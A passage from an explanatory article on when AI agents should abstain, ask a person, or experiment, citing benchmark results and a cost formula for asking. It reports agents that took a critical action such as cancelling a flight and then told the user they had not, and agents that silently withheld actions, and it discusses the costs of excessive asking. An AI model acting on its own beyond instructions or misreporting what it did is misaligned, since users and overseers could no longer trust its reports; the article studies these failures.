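| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The test didn't include GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. Among the models tested, being better at completing tasks didn't make a model better at stopping when it should.

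The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They refused in 63% of the tasks that involved such changes and 62% of those that were only requests for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then told the user that it hadn't.

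Better novelty detection alone wouldn't fix this. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agents had already encountered that reason and carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, similarly found that the models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but their answers didn't identify the unsolvable ones.

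More reasoning may even make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included some with false premises or unknown answers. Finetuning for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) helped but didn't solve the problem.

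### What caution costs

Asking is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. If the agent's own action would be wrong with probability p, the mentor's answer would be wrong with probability q, a mistake costs H and a question costs c, the agent should ask when

(p − q) × H > c

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake (p), the mentor has a 1% chance (q), and asking the mentor costs $20. When a mistake costs $10,000, asking saves $400 on average before the $20 is subtracted, so it is worthwhile. When a mistake costs $100, asking saves only $4, which is less than the cost of the question. If the mentor is as unreliable as the agent, asking saves nothing.

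False alarms take up people's time. The detector in the earlier example flagged 585 inputs out of 10,000, of which only 90 were novel. If the model asks a person about each flagged input and each question takes two minutes, the person spends 19.5 hours answering, or 13 minutes for each novel input. A person who answers hundreds of unnecessary questions may also start approving actions without reading them. Even so, a false alarm that takes two minutes of someone's time is usually better than one that makes an ordinary answer more likely to be wrong.

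Mentors make mistakes even when they pay attention. *From Questions to Decisions*, a November 2026 benchmark, gave four leading models planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some facts missing. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of human replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user left it out 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can make asking look more effective than it is. An agent should check that a reply answers its question before acting on the reply.

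Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the housing office's chatbot tells the Welsh-speaking tenant that it can't help, the tenant may spend the night without heating, so the chatbot should pass the message to someone who can help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent withheld the action without clearly saying so in 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained. That did no damage in the test, but a real user might assume the work was done.

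A fallback that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. Stopping is a reasonable default for a self-driving car on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing. The simple shield for diabetes patients also had this problem, because its fixed response to high glucose could push glucose too low. Designers therefore have to test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it, just as they would test a higher temperature.

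### When a small experiment is better than waiting

If an agent can try something, observe the result and reliably undo it, experimenting may be faster and more accurate than asking someone. For example, if a program has three possible settings, each takes a minute to test on a copy, and the only person who knows the right one will reply in four hours, the agent should test all three.

Sometimes an agent only needs to check for information before it acts. Liu and colleagues describe models that cancelled a passenger's flight and then found no suitable seat on another one. Searching for seats doesn't change any booking, so the models could have searched first and used the result to decide whether to proceed, ask or stop.

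Fully random actions can also be useful when recovery is certain. In the maze task, Xie and colleagues let the agent act at random once its classifier indicated that it was stuck, until the scheduled reset. The agent learned more efficiently with this exploration because it saw more kinds of irrecoverable states, and its classifier got better at recognising them. The extra mistakes did almost no harm because the reset was going to happen anyway.
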